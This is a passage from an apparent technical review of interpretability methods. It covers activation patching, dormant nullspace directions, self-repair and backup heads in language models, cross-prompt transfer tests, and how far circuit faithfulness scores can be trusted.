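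A cosine similarity of 0.97 leaves an error about 23% as long as the vector itself. If the activations at different positions share a large common component, a map can also score well by getting only that component right. The results are consistent with this explanation, since mismatched vectors did about as well as matched ones. The difference between 0.59% and 0.76% is less than one question. Zhang and Xin instead take the damage from mismatched vectors to show that it matters which question a vector comes from.

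The experiment is a weak test of whether activations can carry reasoning from one model to another. The larger model answered fewer than one question in ten correctly to begin with, and the smaller model's activations may not have contained anything that would improve its answers. The damage from replacing activations is more informative, though it was measured in only one pair of models and at one layer. Repairing a computation within a single model is easier, because the map only has to predict an update to the residual stream.

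Zhang and Xin suggest optimising future maps for what the receiving model can do with the inserted activations. This would probably raise the score, but it would also bring back the problems of task-loss matching.

### Controls on the map

One way to measure the map's own contribution is to fit it to a network with random weights. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a randomly initialised network to quantify "unwanted learning" by the map. For a repair map, this means randomising the layers before the gap, keeping the trained layers after it, and fitting the same kind of map with the same data and objective. The score will often be above chance, as it was for probes on untrained networks, so the evidence about the trained layers is how much better the map does with them than with the random ones. On the John-and-Mary task, this difference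 was large for the rotations but almost zero for the eight-layer maps.

Shuffling the targets can test for two problems, depending on how it is done. If the experimenter pairs each training input with a random answer, success on the training set shows how much the map can memorise. If the experimenter relabels consistently, so that every 3 becomes a 7 and every 7 a 3, success on new inputs shows that the map can impose a rule the experimenter chose. The map from colours to digits would probably pass the second test for any assignment of colours, which is a good reason not to credit either network with the original assignment. With direct matching, the equivalent check is to insert activations from the wrong inputs, as Zhang and Xin did.

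Limiting the map's rank also limits what it can supply, but the limit has to suit the task. Ten target states need at most nine directions, and two need only one, so a rank-1 map can restore a choice between two answers by itself. Even a rank-1 map has over 8,000 adjustable numbers when it connects streams of 4,096 entries. A score at a single rank is therefore not very informative. Plotting the score against rank for the trained network and the random one is more informative, because it shows whether the trained network reaches a given score with a lower-rank map.

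The most demanding of these controls is to test the map on a kind of task that was not used to fit it. New examples of the same task aren't enough, since the map from colours to digits scored 100% on unseen coloured patches. In one of Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the non-linear maps failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, so they had learned something about particular names instead of a general variable. The maps in *SHIFT-LLM* do better by this standard, since maps fitted only to activations on web text could not have learned the answers to the test questions.

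## Can performance return by a route the intact model does not use?

Activation patching can restore an answer using values that the model does not normally use to produce it, even though those values come from a real run. When an experimenter copies only part of an activation, the mixture of old and new values can send a signal along a path that carries nothing on ordinary inputs. Later layers can also respond differently after damage, restoring some of the lost performance through components that contributed little before.

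### A direction that is normally silent

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with partial copying in a very small network, which outputs its input unchanged. It takes in a number x and computes three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The first unit holds the input but has no effect on the output, so it is called causally disconnected. The second unit would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 on every input, so it is called dormant. The third unit carries the input to the output.

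Suppose the network is running on 1 and we want to copy in information from a run on 5. We can use the same kind of swap as distributed alignment search, but along a single direction. If h is the current activation, h_source the activation from the other run, and v a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

h′ = h + [v · (h_source − h)] v

Take v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the disconnected unit and the dormant unit in equal parts.

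1. The two activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), so they differ by (4, 0, 4).
2. This difference extends 4/√2 along v. All of it comes from the first unit, because the second is 0 in both runs.
3. Multiplying by v gives (2, 2, 0), so half of the first unit's difference ends up in the second unit.
4. The patched activation is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The output is the same as if we had copied the third unit, although the third unit still holds 1. The disconnected unit supplied the information, and the dormant unit passed it to the output.

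| Copied from the run on 5 into the run on 1 | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

Copying the first two units in full has no effect, because the second unit receives its usual 0. In the last two rows, the two mixed directions have equal and opposite effects on the output, so one could also say that the first two units contain two signals that normally cancel, and that patching along only one of the directions prevents the cancellation.

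The change along the dormant direction is proportional to cos α × sin α, where α is the angle between v and the disconnected direction. This product is largest at 45 degrees, so an equal mixture of the two directions works best.

### The same effect in GPT-2

The feed-forward blocks of a transformer have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each block has a hidden layer of 3,072 units, which its output matrix turns into 768 numbers. The matrix therefore has a nullspace of at least 2,304 dimensions. It maps any change within the nullspace to zero, so the change cannot affect the rest of the model.

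Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the John-and-Mary sentences. Heads in layers 7 and 8 direct the name movers by signalling whether the repeated name came first or second, and the feed-forward block in layer 8 sits between these heads and the name movers. Earlier work had found that the block contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction in the block's hidden layer that would make GPT-2 prefer the wrong name when they copied the activation along it from a sentence with the opposite name order. They tested the direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

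The effect is the fall in the logit difference between the right and wrong names, as a share of its original value. At 100% the difference is zero, and at 200% the wrong name leads by as much as the right name originally did. The table also gives the share of sentences in which the model's answer changed to the wrong name.

| What they copied at the last token | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
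|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden layer of the block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the hidden layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it outside the nullspace | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part of it in the nullspace | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name movers use | 127.5% | 63.1% |
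| Only the part of it that they don't use | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The direction in the feed-forward block behaves like the mixed direction in the small network. Patching along it moves the logits about a quarter of the way towards a complete reversal, equivalent to a recovery fraction of about 0.23. But copying the whole hidden layer, which includes that direction, slightly strengthens the model's preference for the right name. Removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself also eliminates most of the effect.

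The direction in the residual stream passes the same checks. Its effect is similar to that of copying the whole stream, and keeping only the part that the name movers use barely reduces that effect. Makelov and colleagues also found that the heads that signal name position write to this direction, while the layer-8 block does not.

A single direction might be too narrow to capture how the block represents name order, so the search was repeated with 100 dimensions. Patching then reduced the logit difference by more than before, 62%. The reduction shrank to 17% when the nullspace parts were separated from the rest so that a patch could no longer combine the two.

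They then tested whether the block's learned weights matter. They generated a feed-forward block with random weights and outputs of the usual size, and searched its hidden layer for a direction to patch. To keep the model's text coherent, they left the real block in place and added to its output only the change that patching caused in the random block's output. This lowered the logit difference even more than patching the trained block did.

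The result with random weights also matters for repair maps, because a map trained to restore the right answer could use the same kind of route. Its success would then depend almost entirely on where the block sits in the network rather than on what the block has learned. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most feed-forward blocks that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. They found similar directions for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, which is also relevant to where an engineer can edit a fact.

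### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call these directions an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and argue that the nullspace test also rules out good explanations.

Wu and colleagues use the third unit of the small network as their example, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the true carrier of the input. The output weights are (0, 2, 1). The part of the direction (0, 0, 1) that lies along these weights is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the rest, (0, −0.4, 0.8), is in the nullspace. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the whole direction gives an output of 5. Patching only the first part gives 1.8, which keeps 20% of the effect, so by this test the third unit would be an illusion too.

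However, the 20% depends on the vector's length. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is less than half that long. Rescaling it to length 1 brings the output back to 5, so the third unit passes. Wu and colleagues say rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss.

The correction doesn't fix the test in the small network, because the mixed direction also passes. This network has only one output, so the usable parts of both directions lie along the same line. Without rescaling, the mixed direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the third unit does. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the output matrix has 768 outputs and different directions can have different usable parts. Makelov and colleagues rescaled the vector there, so its length doesn't explain the drop from 46.7% to 13.5%.

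Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that inputs cause activations to vary in many directions, and that there is no reason for this variation to avoid the nullspace of the next matrix. A direction that the model uses can therefore have a large component in the nullspace. This seems right, and it means that a large nullspace component is not enough to make a direction suspicious. We also can't dismiss the mixed direction because it produces an activation, (3, 2, 1), that no input would produce, since copying the third unit does the same, giving (1, 0, 5).

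The two sides agree that the small network has no single correct description. Makelov and colleagues show that rotating the axes of its hidden layer makes the mixed direction the one that carries the input, while the other two new axes become disconnected and dormant. An equivalent rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the block's hidden units with the residual stream. Whether the direction in the block is an illusion therefore depends partly on whether attention heads and feed-forward blocks are the right units for an explanation. Makelov and colleagues think they are, because the two kinds of component tend to have different functions.

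The paper also considers whether the block contains two real signals that cancel, but argues that this is unlikely because strong signals that cancel almost exactly are probably rare and random weights produce the same effect. I would add that both descriptions predict that the block in the intact model passes on almost no net information about name order on these sentences.

Wu and colleagues also dispute that the patch found anything to explain. GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right, and the patch in the feed-forward block changed only 4.2% of answers. They treat an interchange intervention accuracy this low as a failure to find any structure, and contrast it with about 85% in their own study of the Alpaca model. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several heads signal name position, so one component shouldn't be expected to change the answer alone. Three components that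 each shifted the logit difference by half would together change the answer reliably.

Requiring high accuracy would have ruled out the direction in the layer-8 block, so Wu and colleagues are right that this example would not easily mislead researchers. But a high accuracy threshold does not rule out every misleading direction. In the factual recall experiments, the learned directions did change the model's answers, and the effect again disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the nullspace part or copied the whole hidden layer. A successful patch along a direction shows that the model can respond to that direction. To claim that the intact model uses it, a researcher also needs evidence that some earlier component writes to it on ordinary inputs.

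### How later layers make up for damage

Dormant directions matter when an experimenter inserts an unusual value, but performance can also return after a component loses its normal output. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured how much each layer mattered to the token *i* that the intact model ranked highest.

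The first measure is the layer's direct effect, or how much its output adds to that token's logit:

direct effect of layer l = [û(aₗ)]ᵢ

Here aₗ is the layer's output at the last position. The function û converts it to logits with the model's final matrix, keeps the normalisation factor at its value in the intact run, and subtracts the mean logit. The second measure is the change in the logit under resample ablation:

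effect of ablating layer l = [π̂(x | do(Aₗ = ãₗ)) − π̂(x)]ᵢ

In this formula, π̂ is the model's final logits with their mean subtracted, x is the prompt, and do(Aₗ = ãₗ) means that the experimenter replaces the layer's output with ãₗ. McGrath and colleagues used replacements from 15 other prompts.

Ablating a layer can also harm later layers, so one would expect the drop in performance to be at least as large as the layer's direct effect. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller. The two measures were also poorly correlated, except in late layers.

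To find out which layers made up the difference, they measured the direct effect of every later layer l again after ablating layer k:

direct effect of layer l after ablating layer k = [û(aₗ | do(Aₖ = ãₖ))]ᵢ

In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18. The direct effect of attention layer 20 rose, while those of the other attention layers hardly changed. Late feed-forward blocks normally lowered the logit of the top token, and after the ablation many of them lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues suggest that these blocks erase part of what attention layers write, so they have less to erase when an attention layer is ablated.

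Suppose an attention layer adds 2.0 to the right answer's logit, a later attention layer adds 0.5, late feed-forward blocks subtract 1.0, and the rest of the model adds 3.0. The logit is 4.5. After an ablation, the earlier attention layer adds nothing, the later one adds 1.3, and the feed-forward blocks subtract only 0.4. The logit falls by only 0.6, to 3.9, even though the ablation removed a direct effect of 2.0.

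McGrath and colleagues call the later attention layer's increased contribution the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They note that the name is not quite accurate, because the compensation is usually incomplete. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages backups to form, cannot explain the effect, because their model was trained without it.

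### How much returns, and how reliably

Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads instead, in several families of models, on text like that used in pretraining. They define self-repair for the correct next token as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

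In the example above, the formula gives −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4, of which 0.8 comes from the later attention layer and 0.6 from weaker erasure. This is the net change in everything except the ablated component, so if the ablation also damages some later components, the formula understates how much the others compensate.

In tests of Pythia-1B on a million tokens, ablating a single head lowered the logit by less than the head's direct effect for many heads. This self-repair was common in later layers across the models tested. It was imperfect, since ablating a head still hurt performance slightly but noticeably on average.

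Self-repair varies widely around these averages from token to token. For the same head, it was sometimes close to zero and sometimes so large that the model did better without the head. Some heads in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects that did not clearly correlate with the change in the logit. Rushing and Nanda say their results rule out a simple rule such as 70% self-repair for all late heads. The figure of about 0.7 that Heimersheim and Nanda cite is therefore a poor estimate of self-repair for a particular head on a particular prompt.

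Some of the repair comes from normalisation, which people don't usually think of as doing anything. Before the final matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Useful heads tend to write in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing one usually makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges every remaining contribution. If S is the factor before the ablation and S′ the factor after it, and no later component responds, then

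change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so the 2% change in scale makes up for 0.19 of the 0.5 that the head contributed.

Rushing and Nanda tested this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M. On the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, the normalisation factor fell in about 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been raising it too. Only normalisation comes after those heads in this model, so it must have caused the increase.

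Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. Part of the rest comes from feed-forward neurons that normally erase what earlier components wrote but erase less after an ablation, which they call anti-erasure. Only a few neurons account for most of this effect on a given prompt, but they vary from prompt to prompt, so it is hard to describe self-repair as one fixed backup circuit.

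### Finding backup heads

In some cases, though, particular heads provide most of the compensation. The best-documented example is again the John-and-Mary task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the intact GPT-2 small has a logit difference of 2.57 in favor of the right name. Removing its three main name movers changes this by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

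A backup like this is hard to find by testing components one at a time. Suppose we take network C, which outputs the larger of two copies of a sum, and add a third unit that has no effect on the output. Zeroing only the second copy or only the new unit doesn't change the output. But if we zero the first copy, also zeroing the second lowers the output to 0, while zeroing the new unit still has no effect.

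Gong and colleagues turn this into a score. For a set S of components that the experimenter has removed, the score of a candidate u is

growth(u) = E(effect of removing u after removing S) − E(effect of removing u alone)

Each effect is a set of changes in the logits. E is the variance of these changes over the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probability for each token and averaged over inputs. A backup component scores high, while a component that never matters or always matters equally scores zero.

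They removed the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head with probability 0.941. That probability was 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model and 0.767 for the best that used only the damaged model. Only eight of the 141 heads are backups, so the ranking is less clean than it would seem from the 0.941 figure. The method's average precision, a measure that is stricter about false alarms near the top, was 0.557 out of 1, compared with 0.098 for the best intact-model method.

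The result depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues also removed sets of three other heads, chosen to match the name movers in depth and in how much damage their removal caused. The score then identified the backups no better than chance, with a probability of 0.40. The backup heads therefore respond to the loss of particular components, unlike the dormant direction in the feed-forward block, which even a block with random weights could produce.

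Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and fixed the heads they had found at their outputs from the intact model. The model's preference for the right name fell sharply, so these heads account for much of the repair. Heads chosen by the same score also completed circuits better than random heads in eight other models, though the evidence that such heads are true backups is strongest for GPT-2 small, where earlier researchers had already identified them.

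### Layers that cancel each other without any damage

Some apparent compensation may be a change in a process that also occurs without intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what each layer adds to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's update tended to partly oppose the previous layer's. The cosine similarity between neighbouring updates averaged about −0.2 and reached −0.4 in some cases. Layers further apart showed no such opposition. The pattern was absent early in the pretraining of the OLMo models and grew stronger as training continued.

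To test whether one layer was responding to the other, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the first layer's update before passing the stream to the next. Doubling the update made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often wrote partly in the direction of the missing update instead. They warn that such extreme changes create states the model never reaches in normal use, and that this reversal may come from a separate self-repair process.

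They also examined how the next layer responds to small changes in different directions. For many of the main directions in the first layer's update, the response was close to −1, meaning that the next layer removes about 1 unit for every unit the first layer adds. For other directions, the response was near 0.5, so the next layer reinforced them. The researchers suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and the next one removes those that don't fit the context, but they didn't test this explanation.

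This kind of correction makes a layer look less important when an experimenter removes it. A layer can write a large update whose main effect the next layer would have undone, so deleting the first layer reduces performance only slightly, even if no backup takes over. But the correction can't explain all self-repair, because Patrawala and colleagues didn't find it in GPT-2, where the backup name movers are well documented.

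### When removal does little harm

The three main name movers help write the correct name in the intact GPT-2, yet removing them lowers the logit difference by only 11%. A researcher who saw this small drop might wrongly conclude that GPT-2 barely uses them. The drop shows that the model can manage without them, which is what an engineer who wants to delete them needs to know, but it doesn't show what they were doing before they were removed.

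If deleting whole layers hardly reduces accuracy, those layers may do little in the intact model, later layers may compensate for their absence, or the next layer may normally cancel most of their output. A researcher can distinguish these possibilities by measuring the layers' direct effects in the intact model, then measuring how later layers' outputs change after the deletion.

If a backup head really contributes nothing in ordinary runs, it isn't part of how the intact model gets its answer, even if it becomes essential once the main heads are removed. A prediction of what happens after that removal still has to include it.

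### Measuring a repair with later layers frozen

Self-repair can also give a repair credit for work that later layers do. This happens when the repair itself changes how those layers behave.

In the numerical example, suppose the disturbance replaces the first attention layer's output with a misleading one that subtracts 1.5 from the right answer's logit, and the later layers don't respond. The repair replaces the misleading output with a constant vector that adds nothing to the logit. Once the misleading output is gone, the later layers start to compensate.

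| Contribution to the right answer's logit | Intact | Disturbed | Repaired | Repaired, later layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attention layer, or its replacement | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Later attention layer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Late feed-forward blocks | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Rest of the model | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Total | 4.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

The recovery fraction is 2.9/3.5, or 0.83. In the last column, the later layers keep the outputs they had in the intact run, and the recovery fraction falls to 1.5/3.5, or 0.43. Nearly half of the apparent recovery therefore came from compensation, and the rest came from removing the misleading value.

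The change in the logit can also understate how much of the missing direct effect a map restores. Suppose an ablation has lowered the logit to 3.9 and the later layers are already compensating. If a map then restores 1.0 of the missing 2.0 in direct effect, the later layers may compensate less, and the logit may rise by only 0.3, to 4.2.

The control has four steps.

1. Run the intact model and store the outputs of the later components, along with the normalisation factors.
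2. Run the disturbed model with and without the repair, and let everything after it respond normally.
3. Repeat both runs with the chosen later components fixed at their stored outputs.
4. Compare the recovery fractions.

If a repair restores the missing activation exactly, freezing the later components makes no difference, because they would have produced their intact outputs anyway. If freezing them causes a large drop in performance, the repair was relying on a change in their behaviour.

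We have to freeze the suspected backups but leave free the components that normally use the repaired activation. If we freeze everything after the gap, the stored outputs already contain much of the answer. In the John-and-Mary task, for example, frozen name movers would keep writing "Mary" even if we removed the heads that direct their attention. Removing those heads would look harmless, and a good repair of their signal would appear to make no difference. Conditional co-ablation is one way to choose which backups to freeze.

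Normalisation's contribution to the repair has to be tested separately. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head and froze every later component, once with the normalisation factor fixed and once with it free to change. The difference between the two runs is the repair due to normalisation alone.

Corrupted inputs, such as noisy embeddings or the misspelt words that Garg and Beck study, need a different control. Later layers may infer the affected tokens from the surrounding words, and freezing those layers at their intact outputs would reintroduce the clean information. A better control is to measure how much performance the model recovers without a repair, at several levels of corruption, and to count only the further recovery that the repair produces.

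## Which tests separate a working repair from the model's mechanism?

The strongest repair is to restore the activation that the intact model computed on the same prompt. This repair uses no fitted map, so it can't do the task for the model. If the experimenter restores a component's whole output, the repair also can't activate a dormant pathway by mixing old and new values.

But this kind of restoration brings back everything a component writes. Suppose a model is working out what time it will be three hours after 2 o'clock, and an attention head writes two numbers. One indicates that the question calls for addition, and the other that the answer should be a clock time. Zeroing the head removes both numbers and restoring it brings both back, so a full recovery could be due to either one. The head may also only be passing on what earlier components computed. *Weight Patching* (2026) lists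 routing and aggregation sites among the places this method can pick out.

To find out which content matters, the experimenter has to move the activation to a prompt where the two possibilities lead to different answers.

### Four tests of an attention head

Quirke did this using four tests on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers such as odd and even, dates, and clock times, with 25 questions of each kind. He used factual questions as a comparison.

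- Necessity: zero a head at every position and measure how far the log-probability of the right answer falls. A head is selective if it does more damage to one kind of question than to any other.
- Decodability: check whether a simple linear classifier can tell from the head's output what kind of computation the prompt requires.
- Same-prompt repair: zero the head, then restore its original output at either the prompt positions or the answer positions.
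- Cross-prompt transfer: record the head's output on a source prompt that requires one operation, and copy it into a matched target prompt that requires another. If the head carries the choice of operation, the model should switch to the answer that the source's operation would give.

Transfer tests need controls because copying in any foreign activation may shift the scores. In the same-computation control, the source prompt requires the same operation as the target but differs in surface form. If this shifts the scores as much as changing the operation does, the effect does not depend on the operation. In the same-answer control, the operations differ but the answers match, which helps detect a patch that only carries the answer. Quirke also copied the head's own output back into the same prompt to check that patching itself did no harm, and used random patches of matched size. He counted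 a transfer as successful only if it changed which answer ranked highest and outperformed the controls.

Classifiers could identify the kind of question from the five most selective heads for a task with an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.93, but they did at least as well with randomly chosen heads from the same layers. Being able to decode this information from a head therefore did not show that the head had a special role.

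### Clock times in Qwen

Removing the five heads most selective for clock times lowered the log-probability of Qwen's right answers by 1.875 nats, dividing their probability by about 6.5. The largest drop for any other kind of question was 0.486 nats. The leading head of the five, in the first layer, is the one whose output at the prompt positions repaired 0.82 of the damage from removing it. By the usual standards, it would be a good candidate for the place where Qwen represents "add these hours".

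Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a matched subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, so its probability more than tripled. But the control, a source prompt with the same operation as the target, produced a larger rise of 1.338. Other candidate answers also rose, including impossible ones and ones in the wrong format. The head carried something broad about the source prompt, not addition in particular. Patching all five heads gave the same pattern, with a rise of 1.328 when the operations differed and 1.600 for the control.

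No other head or set of heads passed. These are all the cases in Quirke's main comparison where restoring the prompt positions repaired most of the damage:

| Model and task | Heads patched | Damage repaired | Change in log-probability of source answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 1 | 0.82 | +1.209 |
| Llama, number properties | 1 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | 1 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
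| Llama, comparison | 1 (another head) | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | 1 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates | 5 | 0.98 | −0.006 |
| Mistral, comparison | 1 | 0.95 | +0.126 |
| Mistral, comparison | 5 | 0.83 | +0.088 |

In the Mistral comparison task, the controls moved about as much as the real transfers. Several heads with near-perfect recovery had almost no effect in a new prompt.

Perfect recovery can also come from a head that isn't specific to the task. On arithmetic prompts in Qwen, restoring the leading head at the answer positions repaired all the damage. But removing that head turned right answers into wrong ones on 9.2% of arithmetic prompts and on up to 10.0% of prompts of other kinds.

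### How much a failed transfer proves

A head can take part in a computation without carrying information about which operation to perform. For example, a head might copy the starting hour into the residual stream. The model would need that head for clock arithmetic, but moving its output between two prompts with the same starting hour should change nothing. The negative results are therefore evidence that these heads don't carry information about the operation, but the heads could still be part of the mechanism.

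They are also weaker than they look, because the target prompt still states its own operation, which remains available to all the other heads. Quirke checked whether this kind of test can detect a state known to carry a task, using a function vector, which is an average direction taken from examples of a task that can make a model perform it. Adding one to Qwen's residual stream raised success from 26.7% to 80% on prompts that left the task unclear, but success stayed at 0% when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. So a state that carries a task can still fail to override an explicit instruction.

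To find a case where overriding works, he trained a tiny two-layer transformer three times to add and subtract single digits, keeping only the last digit of the result. Only one of the three networks stored the choice of operation compactly. In that network, adding the right direction to the residual stream raised the rate of switching to the other operation from 4% to 94%, while the best random control reached 33%. The results from the other two networks are inconclusive because neither had a strong compact state for the intervention to move. Because the successful intervention acted on the residual stream, it doesn't show that patching single heads would detect such a state.

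The full transfer test covered roughly eight of the fifteen combinations of model and task, and most of its results lack confidence intervals. Quirke also tried to steer Qwen on prompts of the form (a ± b) × c, where a probe could easily read which inner operation the prompt required. The model switched to the other operation's answer in none of 32 trials in either direction, so the true rate is below about 11% with 95% confidence. In one direction, though, the intervention hardly affected the output, so we can learn little from that half of the result.

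Transfer worked in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), which studies models that have to complete patterns such as ABA from examples in the prompt. Copying the outputs of selected heads from a prompt with ten examples into one with a single example raised accuracy on ABA from 17% to 88%. Patching only the retrieval heads, the last stage of the proposed circuit, raised it to 67%. The paper argues that copying in the answer would have given 99%, the model's usual score with ten examples, so the shortfall implies that the patch transferred the rule. But a patch that copied the answer imperfectly could also score below 99%. The design guards against this better by using a donor prompt with the same rule but entirely different words. The task was also easier than Quirke's, because a prompt with one example gives the patch little to override.

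### When a faithfulness score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers often propose a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections, as the mechanism of a behaviour. They score its faithfulness by replacing all signals outside the circuit and measuring how closely the output still matches the full model's. This is a large-scale recovery test, since it disturbs almost everything in the model and checks how much performance the circuit can sustain.

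Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether such scores choose the better of two circuits of the same size. Their main score is

F = − average over prompts of Σ p(t) · log[p(t) / q(t)]

where p(t) is the probability the intact model gives to token t, and q(t) is the probability under the circuit. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two distributions match, so higher values of F are better. They judged which circuit was really better by a second measure, Q, the share of new prompts on which the circuit and the intact model gave the same answer. (For one task, Q was the share of correct answers.) When measuring Q, they always replaced the signals outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. A pair is misranked if F prefers the circuit with the lower Q.

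One study ran four search algorithms 30 times each on four tasks that earlier researchers had analysed, including the John-and-Mary sentences. It cut every circuit to the size of the published circuit for that task. When activations from other prompts were used as replacements, the share of misranked pairs ranged from 13.2% to 24.4%, depending on the algorithm.

These percentages include pairs with equal Q, which can't be misranked. Of the 5,316 pairs, 4,494 differed in Q, and the score did worse on those than the headline figures suggest:

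| Signals outside the circuit replaced with | Pairs misranked | Share of the 4,494 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from other prompts | 959 | 21% |
| Averages | 1,467 | 33% |
| Zeros | 2,192 | 49% |

With zeros, the score was close to chance. Part of the gap between the rows comes from how Q was measured, because only the first row's score uses the same kind of replacement as Q.

Many of the errors were small. In the first row, the median loss from a misranking was 0.67 percentage points of Q. Each circuit faced 100 test prompts with three sets of replacement activations, so on most of the tasks this is two answers out of 300, which could easily be chance. Only 36 of the 959 misrankings lost five points or more. But the losses can be large under zero ablation. When Geng and colleagues made small and large random edits to a published circuit for comparing years, the score with zeros misranked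 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

### Restoring the context

Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to context distortion, which is close to what Li and Janson call spoofing. In context distortion, the replacement signals change how the circuit's components behave, so a circuit may score well because it tolerates the replacements rather than because it reproduces the original computation.

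The test of this used 100 misranked pairs, chosen because the error appeared on two separate sets of prompts and meant a loss of at least half a point. Each trial restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits and recalculated F. Each pair had trials with up to 50 selections of connections, and the successful selections were then checked on new prompts. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection gave the better score to the circuit with the higher original Q. In 60 pairs this worked at the smallest of the five levels of restoration, where the median successful selection covered 17 connections.

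The result is good evidence that these rankings depend on the context. It's weaker evidence that the intact signals corrected a distortion, because there are only two possible rankings and the search had many chances to find the other one. The study had no matched random controls. A useful control would be to run the same search on correctly ranked pairs. If restoration reversed those rankings just as often, it would be changing preferences in general rather than fixing errors. Geng and colleagues also warn that the restored signals may supply information that the circuit would not compute itself.

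Q measures agreement in outputs, as they acknowledge, so the "better" circuit need not be closer to the mechanism. Suppose the intact model always gives its top answer 90% probability and the alternative 10%. Circuit 1 gives them 51% and 49% on every prompt. Circuit 2 matches the intact model exactly on 95% of prompts and gives them 40% and 60% on the rest. Circuit 1 scores higher on Q, with 100% agreement to circuit 2's 95%, but circuit 2 scores much higher on F, with −0.03 to circuit 1's −0.35. If Q defines which circuit is better, F has misranked the pair, but few people would say that circuit 1 is the better account of the model.

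The study's second set of tasks supports the same point with real networks, using ten small models built to contain a known computation. In one model, the circuit for that computation had a Q of 97.8%, but the circuits that each of the four algorithms found averaged between 98.5% and 100%. Choosing by Q would therefore favour other circuits over the known mechanism. The study establishes that two reasonable measures of recovered behaviour can rank circuits differently, and that the choice of replacement values affects how often they do.

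### An audit of head ablations in GPT-2

Mistakes in implementing a test can matter as much as its logic. Huang found the faulty code for zeroing heads while auditing an existing implementation. A simple example with two heads reproduces the error. The heads output 3 and 1, and the layer's output matrix turns these into their sum and difference, (4, 2). Zeroing the first head before this step correctly gives (1, −1). Zeroing the first entry afterwards gives (0, 2), which is what the layer would produce if the heads had output 1 and −1. The faulty version therefore changes both heads without fully removing either. Huang's corrected code includes automatic tests to check that only the chosen head's values change and that the original output returns when the ablation ends.

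She tested GPT-2 small on two tasks. In one, it had to continue a repeated sequence of four random words, and it was right 99.5% of the time. The other was the simple sums on which it scores zero. She used half of the word-copying examples to choose the five attention heads whose removal hurt copying most, then measured their effect on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average.

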